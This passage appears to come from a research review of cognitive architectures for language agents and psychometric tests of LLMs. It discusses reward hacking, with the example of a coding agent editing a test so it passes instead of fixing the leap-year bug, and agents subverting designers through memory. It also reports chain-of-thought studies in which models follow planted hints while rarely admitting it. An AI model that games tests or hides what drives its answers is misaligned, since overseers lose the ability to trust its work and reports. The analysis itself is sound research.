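*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) adapted these ideas to language models in a framework called CoALA. A language model on its own retains nothing from one call to the next. CoALA therefore gives the agent a working memory for current observations and goals, an episodic memory for past experiences, a semantic memory for facts, and a procedural memory for skills. The procedural memory includes the model's weights and the code that runs the agent.

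Suppose that a coding agent has to repair a calendar program that wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. It might proceed as follows:

1. **Perceive.** The agent runs the program's tests and puts the report of a failed test into working memory, next to its goal.
2. **Retrieve.** It searches its long-term memories and finds last week's repair of a similar bug, along with the fact that a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it.
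3. **Propose.** The agent's code inserts all this into a prompt, and the language model suggests two actions. One is to correct the leap-year rule, and the other is to change the test so that it expects a 29 February in 2100.
4. **Choose.** A fixed rule, a learned estimate or the language model itself gives each action a value, and the agent picks the higher one.
5. **Act.** The agent edits the file, runs the tests again and puts the result into working memory.
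6. **Store.** It writes a record of the repair to episodic memory. In CoALA, each cycle ends in either an outside action or a write to long-term memory, so storing takes a cycle of its own.

The retrieval step largely determines what information is available to the model. Generative Agents, one of the systems CoALA describes, scores each stored event for recency, importance and relevance. If it simply added the scores, a recent but irrelevant event with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would total 1.2. Last week's repair, with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, would total 1.8 and go into the prompt.

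CoALA is a framework for describing and designing agents, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls it a design language more than a new system. Designers can use CoALA to identify what an agent lacks. ReAct, for example, reasons and acts but has no long-term memory. But finding a missing part does not show that adding it would improve the agent.

*Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026) describes a prototype that runs a simpler cycle, modelled on ACT-R, with a small language model. Each item in its memory contains, in ordinary language, a piece of knowledge, the goal for which it is useful and the state of working memory in which it applies. The agent converts its current goal and working memory into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, finds the stored item that matches best and adds it to the prompt. If the goal is to solve 3x + 4 = 19,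 it might retrieve the advice to subtract the constant from both sides. The agent repeats this cycle until it reports the correct answer. A person can read everything the memory contributed to each step but cannot see how the language model used it.

Categories borrowed from psychology can also leave important choices open. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that CoALA names semantic and episodic memory separately but does not give them different rules for how long their contents last. An agent should keep a fact until better evidence replaces it, whereas its memory of a user correcting it yesterday should fade unless it leads to a lasting change in behaviour. An engineer has to work out such rules before the distinction has any effect.

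### Sun's case for joining language models to Clarion

Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, proposes integrating language models and cognitive architectures much more closely. Sun, a cognitive scientist, developed Clarion, an architecture with four subsystems: one for action, one for reasoning and factual memory, one for motivation, and one that monitors and regulates the others. Each subsystem has two levels. The lower level is a neural network that handles implicit processes such as intuition and habit, and the upper level uses symbols and rules for explicit, deliberate thought.

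In this dual-process theory, Sun distinguishes the two levels by how they represent and process information, rather than by speed. He argues that language models belong at the lower level because, like human intuition, they pick up statistical patterns from extensive repeated experience and often reason by association. He cites experiments in which language models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable.

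In the combined design, the upper level would prompt the language model, check its answer against explicit rules, and correct or replace it if necessary. For example, the language model might accept the argument "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" because the conclusion sounds true. The upper level could apply the rules of logic and reject the argument, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Clarion could also extract explicit rules from the language model's behaviour, and could train the language model on rules until it followed them without prompting.

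Sun and his colleagues tested the original Clarion against human data on skill learning, reasoning and creative problem solving. In those studies, the two levels together learned faster and performed better than either would alone. But the lower level then consisted of much simpler networks, and Sun reports no experiment with the new version, which he calls Clarion_L in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024). His only demonstration with a language model is a puzzle about planting four trees at equal distances from one another. The model failed at first, but when the prompt added that the task had a simple solution and asked for it in fewer than 30 words, it correctly proposed planting the trees at the corners of a tetrahedron. Sun thinks this arguably shows the value of symbolic guidance. But no symbolic system produced the hint, and with only one puzzle, the model may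 have succeeded by chance.

Sun's proposal for motivation bears more directly on reward training. In Clarion, a situation activates drives, the system selects a goal that would satisfy them, and the goal guides its actions. An action's payoff depends on how well it satisfies the drives. This payoff need not be behaviourist in Byrnes's sense, because it depends partly on the agent's own drives. Sun expects human-like motives to make an AI more consistent and better aligned with human values.

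He does not test that claim, and the list of drives gives reason to doubt it. The list includes affiliation and deference but also power and autonomy, which many developers would rather keep out of an AI. People have all of these drives and still cheat. An agent rewarded for satisfying a drive for achievement could also learn to fake achievement, much as a model trained with RLVR can learn to pass the tests without doing the task.

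### ReSynth and the argument from systematicity

Sun keeps the language model and adds a symbolic level. Eponon and colleagues want a deeper change, because they think that present architectures mix reasoning, purpose and knowledge in the same weights, so that developers cannot change one without disturbing the others. Their proposed architecture, ReSynth, separates three components:

- The Intellect reasons in the same way about any subject.
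- The Identity supplies the purpose and directs the Intellect's attention.
- The Memory records which constraints the Intellect has found and which operations it applied.

The Intellect has two operations. Decomposition extracts the constraints that govern an observed example. Recomposition generates everything that satisfies those constraints, including examples that were never observed. From "John loves Mary", for example, decomposition might extract the rule that a sentence consists of a name, a verb and another name. With two names and one verb, recomposition then generates four sentences: "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John", "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". Eponon and colleagues also require closure, which means that each operation's results must be valid inputs to the other. They conclude that this kind of systematicity then follows from the design itself.

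But closure alone does not guarantee this. Suppose decomposition also extracts the constraint that the first name must be John. Recomposition then gives only "John loves Mary" and "John loves John". Both are valid inputs, so the operations still satisfy the definition of closure, but the system cannot produce "Mary loves John". Aizawa used a similar machine to argue against older theories of mental representation. ReSynth would be systematic only if decomposition reliably found the right constraints, and Eponon and colleagues do not specify how it would. They might answer that the Identity directs the search, but a designer would still have to choose an Identity that directs it well.

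ReSynth is a conceptual proposal. Eponon and colleagues say they are still working out its full formal specification and its application to parsing sentences. As indirect evidence, they cite studies in which networks with separate modules forgot less when learning new tasks and combined what they knew more effectively. These studies support modularity in general but do not test ReSynth's division into three modules.

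They describe the Identity as alignment by design, because it would shape reasoning from the start instead of correcting outputs afterwards. It would help if developers could inspect a system's purpose and replace it without retraining everything else, but developers would still need a way to specify it. If they trained the Identity by rewarding the system's outputs, different purposes could earn the same reward, as the two coding policies did.

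### Can current models recombine what they know?

The case for a new architecture depends partly on how badly existing ones perform. Eponon and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models specialised in mathematics failed to chain two school problems. Chaining is a good test because it allows a clear prediction. If a model solves each problem 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it should solve the pair about 81% of the time. A score of 50% would reveal an additional difficulty with combining the problems.

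They also cite SCAN, a 2018 test in which a network might learn "walk twice" and "jump" and then have to carry out "jump twice". Accuracy fell sharply on such new combinations. But the researchers tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and trained them from scratch on a tiny artificial language, so the results are weak evidence about later language models.

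Their claim that models have persistent difficulty with ARC puzzles has held up worst, and not only on the first version of the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is much harder because the model must discover the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments by acting in them. People can solve all the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper "ARC-AGI-3", the best model at the time of release scored 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, the foundation's page "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" reported a score of 62.7% for that model under the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the test in the same way.

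These results make it hard to argue that current designs cannot handle unfamiliar combinations, although an average score of 62.7% still includes many failures. The average also doesn't show whether a model that solves one problem would solve close variants of it. To test that, researchers would need to pair the problems, as in the chaining test. Eponon and colleagues concede that many useful systems work without guaranteed systematicity. They expect future problems to require it, but call this an empirical bet.

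The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with a harness that uses OpenAI's context-management features, and the score rose to 99.9%. How context is handled outside the network evidently matters a great deal, which gives some support to designers who want to build better memory around a model. But good context management may not draw on theories of human memory at all, so the result does not necessarily support basing that memory on cognitive psychology.

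### Memory that grows during training

Some researchers have tested the "less is more" hypothesis, which holds that children learn grammar well partly because their limited working memory makes them concentrate on short, simple patterns. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) traces the computational version of this idea to Jeffrey Elman, whose recurrent networks learned syntax better when they started with short, simple sequences.

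Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, imitated a child's growing memory in a transformer. When the network decides how much attention to pay to an earlier token, their method subtracts a penalty from that token's similarity score:

penalty = m × distance

The number m starts high and shrinks by a constant factor after each pass through the training data. Suppose it starts at 0.8 and halves each time. On the first pass, a token five positions back has a penalty of 4, which multiplies its weight by e^−4, or about 0.02, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. On the fourth pass, the penalty is 0.5 and the multiplier is about 0.61. The model thus learns mostly from nearby words at first and takes in more distant ones later.

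The model was tiny, with four layers and, if those layers had GPT-2's usual proportions, roughly 3 million weights outside its vocabulary tables. Mita and colleagues trained it for ten passes on 5 million words of speech addressed to children, and separately on 500,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They gave it pairs of sentences and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one. Random guessing would score 50%. The main baseline was an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size without a memory limit.

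| Memory during training | Child-directed speech | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Fixed limit | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Grows at a steady rate | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Grows quickly, then levels off | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Shrinks | 56.5% | 52.9% |

The model with shrinking memory is the most useful control because it uses the same mechanism in reverse. Its low score suggests that the direction of change matters and that the penalty alone does not explain the gain. The control is imperfect, though, because this model also finishes training with the tightest memory limit. The human-like curve beat steady growth by only about half a percentage point, so the experiment supports gradual growth much better than it supports the particular shape of human development.

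The average also hides large differences between kinds of grammar. After training on child-directed speech, the score for words such as "any", which usually need a negative or a question, rose from 53.9% to 85.0%. For ellipsis, in which a sentence leaves out words that the listener can supply, the score fell from 73.3% to 43.1%. On subject-verb agreement, one of the most basic rules of English, all of the models stayed close to 50%, which is about what they would score by guessing.

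The method would probably do little for a large model. A bias towards nearby words is most useful when there is too little text to show which distant words matter, and large models train on far more text than this one. Mita and colleagues present the method as a possible way to make training more data-efficient, and it may help there. It also applies to pre-training, so it does not change what a later reward encourages.

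A human-like limit can make a model less human-like in other ways. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that transformers with fading memory learned language better but predicted human reading times less accurately. Experiments therefore need to measure separately whether a borrowed mechanism improves learning and whether it makes the model resemble a person.

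### Memory slots and inner speech

Jeffrey Queißer and Jun Tani at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) combined working memory with a form of inner speech. Their system has a short-term memory and learns to "mumble" to itself, according to OIST's *AI learns better when it talks to itself*. The Brighter Side of News' *AI systems learn better when trained with inner speech like humans* describes it as a stacked recurrent network with several working-memory modules, which receives a pattern unfolding over time and then a goal in words. Queißer and Tani based its behaviour on active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to make its observations match its predictions.

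The network did better with inner speech and several memory modules together, especially when handling several tasks or carrying out long sequences of actions. It also generalised better to new combinations of tasks. Queißer stresses that the system can learn from sparse data, and calls it a lightweight complement to models that need large datasets. He also says that the benefit depended on how the training data taught the system to talk to itself, as well as on its architecture.

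The results probably will not transfer directly, because a small recurrent network that learns short patterns has little in common with a pre-trained transformer. Reasoning models already apply the general idea by writing to themselves before they answer, but their developers arrived at this mainly through prompting and reward training. Large models could still benefit from separate memory slots, but testing this would require a comparison with equal computation.

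*MIRROR* (2025) proposes a comparison that would test the psychology more directly. Its conversational system has one component that talks to the user, one that manages an inner monologue and one that combines the results into a running account of the conversation. The account is in the first person ("I understand that the user has...") because psychologists think inner speech helps people regulate themselves. *MIRROR* predicts that this system will be more coherent than one with a third-person account or no such framing. The three versions could have the same parts and use about the same amount of text, so a difference between them would be hard to attribute to extra computation. It might still reflect the style of the pre-training text rather than self-regulation.

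### Built-in structure or more computation

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", made the best-known objection to such designs in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their understanding of human thinking into their systems, which helps for a while, but general methods that learn or search with more computation eventually outperform those systems. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, a carefully designed explicit level or growing memory will help small models but become unnecessary as models improve.

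Sun accepts that larger language models might eventually handle all the symbolic reasoning they lacked when he wrote. He cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who predicted that computers would never beat the best chess players because they lacked human intuition, before Deep Blue did so largely by brute force. Progress since Sun wrote has made his concession look wise. The objection does not rule out every kind of designed structure, however, since a transformer is itself one, and the harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score.

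Sun's better reply is that, besides any gain in performance, a separate symbolic system lets people follow, explain and control what it does. He would keep it for this reason even if a language model could do all the symbolic reasoning. Sutton's argument does not address this, because the method that performs best can still be difficult to supervise.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes an agent of this kind, built on Soar and connected to a simulated household environment. A language model translates between ordinary language and Soar's symbols, and the Soar agent checks the model's responses against its knowledge of the current situation. For example, the agent could reject a response that placed a mug in the fridge if its memory recorded the mug on the table.

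But the agent can catch only errors that conflict with something it knows. If it has no record of the mug, it may accept the false report, just as a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. The separation also makes only part of the system readable. A person can inspect the symbols, the rules and the text given to the language model, but the model's choice still comes from its activations. The more the system relies on the language model, the less a person can learn from the explicit parts about why the system acted. A designer who wants better oversight may therefore have to give the explicit parts real control over decisions, even if the system then performs somewhat worse.

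### What an architecture could do about reward hacking

Mita and colleagues tested grammar, Queißer and Tani tested how well a network generalised across tasks, and Sun tried a puzzle. None of these experiments and demonstrations measured reward hacking, so they cannot support the claim that a more human-like architecture would prevent it.

The calendar example suggests that an architecture could help or hurt. The agent proposed two actions, correcting the leap-year rule and changing the test. If it values actions only by whether the tests will pass, it values both equally, so dividing the agent into modules has not removed the incentive to cheat. An explicit rule against editing tests would remove the second option, but a developer could write the same rule into an ordinary agent.

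Long-term memory creates another risk. If the agent changes the test and stores the episode as a success, it may retrieve that episode the next time a test fails and cheat again, even if its weights haven't changed. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* warns that letting an agent write to its procedural memory, where skills are stored, is much riskier than letting it record facts or experiences, because the new code could introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions. Changing the procedures it uses to learn and make decisions is risky for the same reason.

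Overseers can read and delete a stored episode, which they cannot do with a habit that RLVR has spread across billions of weights. An architecture that stores episodes might therefore make some reward hacking easier to find and undo, even if it did not make the agent less inclined to cheat.

Researchers could test architectures modelled on human cognition with the arithmetic game in which Khalifa and colleagues counted cheating. They could put the same language model into an ordinary agent and into one with separate memories and an explicit checker, give both the same reward and the same amount of computation, and compare how often each cheats and how much of the cheating overseers find. They would also need a third agent, an ordinary one with the checker's rules added to its verifier. Helff and colleagues prevented a shortcut by changing only the verifier, so the rules alone might explain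 any improvement.

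## Questionnaires, behavioural tests and written reasoning as measures of internal states

The easiest way to look for an internal state is to ask the model about it, or to give the model a task and see what it does. Neither method requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can use both on commercial models. Psychologists cannot observe people's beliefs and feelings directly either, and they have worked out what evidence a test needs before its score counts as a measurement.

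### When a score counts as a measurement

A test must first be reliable, which means that it gives similar results on repetition and that its items agree with one another. Psychologists often report the agreement as Cronbach's alpha. If a questionnaire has k items and any two of them correlate at r on average, then in the standardised version

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. If the average correlation between items is 0.3, ten items give an alpha of 0.81 and thirty give 0.93. A long questionnaire can therefore be very reliable even though its items are only weakly correlated, and researchers cannot tell from a high alpha what the items have in common.

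Construct validity needs evidence from outside the questionnaire. For example, scores on an extraversion test should predict how much people talk at a party and should not mainly reflect their wish to make a good impression.

A test score must also mean the same thing in the group taking the test as in the group the test was built for. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and they check it partly by looking at which answers go together. People who call themselves talkative usually also call themselves outgoing, so it makes sense to add the two answers. If a language model's answers don't go together like this, it is unclear what their sum measures in the model. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' self-reports failed tests of measurement invariance.

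Suppose a questionnaire measures extraversion with two statements, "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with the second statement counts against extraversion, so the tester reverses that answer by subtracting it from 6. A model that answers 5 to both statements therefore scores 5 and 1, an average of 3. It appears moderately extraverted, like a person who answered 3 to both, even though it agreed with two contradictory statements.

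Psychologists call this habit acquiescence. The tester can detect it by averaging the answers before reversing any of them, which gives 5 for the model but 3 for both the moderate person and a clear extravert who answers 5 and 1. Without reversed items, the agreeing model would have got the highest possible score for extraversion. Reversed items remove that error, but the model's answers still contain no information about its extraversion.

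How much evidence researchers need depends on what they claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs "I am anxious". A psychologist who uses the sentence as a research tool, such as material for an experiment with people, needs to know only that it works for that purpose. Treating it as a measurement of anxiety in the model is a much bigger claim and needs more evidence.

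Tests of ability have similar problems. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns of "measurement phantoms", findings that come from the method rather than from any psychological property. Its examples include models that passed Sally–Anne tests but failed when researchers slightly reworded or translated the story, or when characters' beliefs changed during it. Some of these results date from 2023, so current models may do better. Rewording is still a useful check, because if a test measures reasoning about beliefs, changing details irrelevant to those beliefs shouldn't change the result.

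### Self-described personality and behaviour

Most personality tests on language models use the Big Five, a set of traits that psychologists derived from how people describe themselves and one another: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six pre-trained models with their post-trained versions. On self-report questionnaires, the post-trained models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied about 40% less across repetitions and prompts. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it does not show how much of the change came from rewards.

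The researchers then tested whether these self-descriptions predicted behaviour in 12 post-trained models. In one task, a model decided how many cards to turn over when most cards won points but a few lost many. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Based on research on people, each trait should relate to each task in a particular way; for instance, more extraverted people take more risks.

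Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better. Qwen3-235B matched the human direction in 82% of cases, GPT-4o in 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64%, though only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance. Prompting the models to adopt an agreeable persona sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on their sycophancy.

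One possible explanation is that the Big Five traits are too broad. Even in people, they rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20. Kocielnik and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the earlier study, therefore turned to the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that the best predictor of what people will do is what they intend to do in that particular situation. They asked the model whether it intended to turn cards over carefully in this game, whereas a Big Five questionnaire might ask whether it is cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

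The narrower questions predicted behaviour much better when the model answered them and did the task in the same conversation. Across 11 models, the average correlation was 0.22 for the card game, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for the confidence task. No Big Five trait averaged more than 0.07 on any of these tasks. But results varied widely between models. Over all the tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what its answers indicated.

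For stereotyped associations the correlation was also negative, at −0.59, so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more biased answers. This is consistent with the theory of Kocielnik and colleagues, who had expected a mismatch because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But a developer who chose a model based on its stated intentions would have picked a more biased one.

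In a single conversation, the model can read its questionnaire answers while it does the task. To remove this influence, the researchers ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The link between answers and behaviour remained for stereotyped associations, and to some extent for the confidence task, but not for sycophancy. The models' sycophantic behaviour was itself inconsistent from one conversation to the next. Kocielnik and colleagues think that the questions had influenced this behaviour, because a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to adopt it. If so, the questionnaire partly caused the behaviour that it appeared to predict. It is of little use for predicting which models will flatter their users, since users will not have given the model a questionnaire first.

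The gap may also exist because human traits do not describe how models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about language model behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. He put each item to 25 models 30 times and found that the answers clustered into five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors were very reliable, with alphas of at least 0.93, and reappeared when he repeated the analysis on the other half of the data.

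Contreras also collected 2,500 of the models' answers to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all of them on the same five properties, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The human and model ratings agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.51. The questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings.

Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the correlation of only 0.18 between self-reported and rated responsiveness. The responsiveness ratings had a reliability of 0.47, so even a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with them at no more than about √0.47, or 0.69. Dividing 0.18 by 0.69 gives an estimated correlation of 0.26 for ratings without noise. After this correction, the correlations for four of the five factors were between −0.18 and 0.26. The correlation for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71, but with only 25 models,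 the uncorrected figure could be due to chance. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

Guardedness gives the clearest evidence of a gap between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings because people rated it more consistently than any other property. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. The models' rankings also depended on the question format. Contreras wrote some items as statements to agree with and others as short scenarios with four options, and the two formats produced unrelated rankings.

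The language-model judges were a less independent check on the questionnaire than they seemed. For responsiveness, the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who checked it using only language models would have concluded that it worked well. Contreras calls this result suggestive because it rests on a single test that only just reached significance.

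He thinks post-training may teach models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. This is plausible because a reward for a good self-description depends on how the description reads. Whatever the cause, the study shows that the mismatch can't be blamed on psychologists' categories. It also counts against one simple way of bringing psychology into language models, which is to question a model about its traits and then adjust the training until the answers look healthy.

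### Induced emotional states

Emotions change faster than traits, so an experimenter can try to produce one and then look for its effects. Magdalena Wekenborg, Jakob Kather and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology did this with six language models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. According to *Advancing research on the human mind*, a release from their research centre, EKFZ for Digital Health, they used standardised texts to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress. They measured each state with the kind of rating scale psychologists use with people.

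The ratings changed as intended, and Wekenborg told Nautilus that the effects were specific. A text meant to cause sadness raised the score for sadness but not for anger or disgust. After the sad text, the model also completed sentences with more negative words, as people with depression tend to do. A mindfulness exercise, in the same words therapists use with people, lowered the ratings again. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues had reported something similar for GPT-4 in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. Its anxiety scores rose after traumatic stories and fell after relaxation exercises, though not to their starting level.

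In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, Héctor Aceituno Cea, a neurosurgeon commenting as an outside expert, praised a control in which the models received neutral text instead of the mindfulness exercise. Their scores fell much less, so a few more turns alone did not explain the calming effect. He also noted that the researchers ran each condition only five times, that sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels after the exercise, and that only one model took the sentence-completion test. The evidence that an induced emotion biases a model's other answers is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes the ratings.

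The bigger difficulty is that a model could produce all of these results by recognising the experiment. Language models are trained on a great deal of psychology, including descriptions of how experimenters induce sadness and what sad people then do. In the interview with Nautilus, Wekenborg said that audiences often ask whether the model recognises the study design and gives the answers it expects the experimenter to want. She conceded that this was possible and that she and her colleagues do not know, but said they do know that the output changes.

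This is a good reply if the concern is how a chatbot will treat its users. A chatbot that becomes gloomier after a distressing conversation may endanger a depressed person, whatever causes the change. But the reply does little to establish an internal state, because the rating and the completed sentences may both come from what the model has read about sadness. In people the two measures are more independent, since most participants do not know which bias the experimenter is looking for. An even simpler explanation for the sentence completions is that a network trained to predict text should assign sad words a higher probability after a sad passage, just as it does cooking terms after a recipe.

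Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the model that the experimenters expect sadness to make people's sentences more cheerful. If the completions became more cheerful, the model would be following the expectation. If they stayed gloomy, that would be evidence against a wish to please, but ordinary text prediction could still explain the result. Wekenborg compares the present situation to the period before brain imaging, when behaviourists treated the mind as a black box, and looks to studies that check a model's reports by altering its activations.

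### A model of polite speech as a measuring instrument

Cognitive psychologists seldom rely on self-reports alone. They often use a formula that predicts behaviour from a few quantities, such as how much someone values honesty, and estimate those quantities by fitting the formula to what the person did. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models with a formula for polite speech that Erica Yoon and colleagues had developed for people.

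In their task, someone asks a friend what she thought of a cake, a poem or a presentation. The model learns how many stars out of five the friend would really give it and chooses what she would say from eight phrases, which consist of four descriptions and their negations. The formula assumes that the speaker imagines how the listener will interpret each phrase and gives it a value:

value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation

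Information is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true rating. Kindness is the average number of stars the listener will infer. Self-presentation is higher if the listener will infer the balance between informing and being kind that the speaker wants to project. A separate parameter, φ, represents that balance and ranges from 0, for a speaker who wants to seem purely kind, to 1, for one who wants to seem purely informative. The probability of choosing a phrase is proportional to e^(α × value), so a speaker with a higher α picks the most valuable phrase more consistently.

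Take a cake that deserves one star and a choice between "terrible" and "not amazing", and leave self-presentation out for simplicity. Suppose that after hearing "terrible" the listener would give a one-star rating a probability of 70% and expect 1.4 stars on average. After "not amazing", the figures are 25% and 2.6 stars. With weights of 0.8 for information and 0.2 for kindness, the values are

terrible: 0.8 × ln 0.70 + 0.2 × 1.4 ≈ −0.01

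not amazing: 0.8 × ln 0.25 + 0.2 × 2.6 ≈ −0.59

If α is 3, the speaker says "terrible" about 85% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the same speaker would say it about 28% of the time. Murthy and colleagues count how often a language model chooses each phrase for each rating, then work backwards to estimate which weights, φ and α would make those counts most likely.

They fitted the formula to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at three levels of reasoning effort. Compared with models that did not reason, φ was about 0.23 higher at low effort and 0.21 higher at medium effort, so the reasoning models projected more concern for information. Increasing effort beyond the low setting made no significant difference. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because it set GPT-4o against o4-mini for OpenAI and Gemini 2.0 Flash against Gemini 2.5 Flash for Google, and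 those models differ in much more than whether they reason.

Instructions had clearer effects. When models were instructed to make the listener feel good, φ fell sharply, the weight on information fell and the weight on self-presentation rose. Murthy and colleagues had predicted roughly this pattern for sycophancy, in which a speaker wants to seem kind but puts little weight on either informing the listener or being kind. They suggest testing models trained to be sycophantic. That test would be more convincing, because prompting a model to flatter largely determines the result.

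The researchers also used the formula to track changes during reward-based training. They trained one Qwen and one Llama model on each of two sets of preference data, using either Direct Preference Optimization or Proximal Policy Optimization, which made eight combinations. The fitted weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions increased the weight on information, while data that emphasised being helpful and harmless increased the weight on kindness. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the algorithm. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout, and training on the same data did not make their weights converge.

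A developer could use such estimates to notice early that training is making a model flatter users more. Psychology provides a compact description of behaviour for this purpose, and the model's internal workings need not resemble a person's. The difference between the algorithms may be larger than this experiment suggests, because each run made only one pass through the data and the reward model was trained on parts of the same two data sets.

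### Why a good fit does not reveal the process

Different settings of the formula can produce the same choices. In the cake example, a speaker who gives information a weight of 0.8 and the listener's feelings a weight of 0.2, with an α of 3, says "terrible" about 85% of the time. So does a speaker who cares only about information but chooses less consistently, with an α of 1.7. Researchers can usually tell such speakers apart by testing more ratings and phrases, but Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters of a formula with this many interacting parts can be hard to estimate robustly.

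Even if a single setting fits the data best, the network may not be calculating anything like the formula. The task has five ratings and eight phrases, so a table of 40 probabilities would reproduce a model's choices perfectly without representing a listener or kindness, or weighing one aim against another. A language model might also have learned from online reviews that people describe bad cakes as "not amazing". The formula would fit that habit well because the reviewers were weighing honesty against kindness.

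Murthy and colleagues checked that their fitted parameters predicted choices not used in the fitting. The mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random, which shows that the fitted parameters capture something real about the models' behaviour. However, random settings of the same formula are an easy standard to beat, so the result does not show that the polite-speech formula is better than a rival explanation.

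Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, describes a philosophical disagreement about models of the mind. Some researchers accept a model if it reliably predicts what people do, even if nobody understands how it works. Others also want evidence about the internal process, because a system can reach correct results by a flawed procedure. For a developer, good predictions are enough if the conditions stay the same, but not if the model will meet situations that the test did not cover.

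*Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) reports that language models used to predict people's behaviour from descriptions of experiments often picked up accidental patterns in the data. Under new experimental conditions, their predictions became very inaccurate and sometimes reversed the true relationship. These were predictions about people, but fitting a human formula to a language model carries the same risk. A stronger test of the polite-speech formula would estimate the formula's weights for a language model from its responses about cakes and poems, then use them to predict how bluntly it reviews a user's code or business plan.

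### Chain of thought as evidence

The value of a model's chain of thought as evidence depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the model's answer. Chain of thought might seem a better source than a questionnaire because the model produces it while working on the task, and the text can influence the answer.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that could sway the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic altered the reasoning itself by cutting it short or inserting a mistake.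 If the answer stays the same after such a change, the model probably did not need that part of the text. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested reasoning models in 2025 by asking each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. After a correction for switches that would have happened by chance, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, so current models may have quite different rates.

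The same researchers also trained models in environments that rewarded them for following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most of the environments they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. One would expect this if the reward depends only on the final answer.

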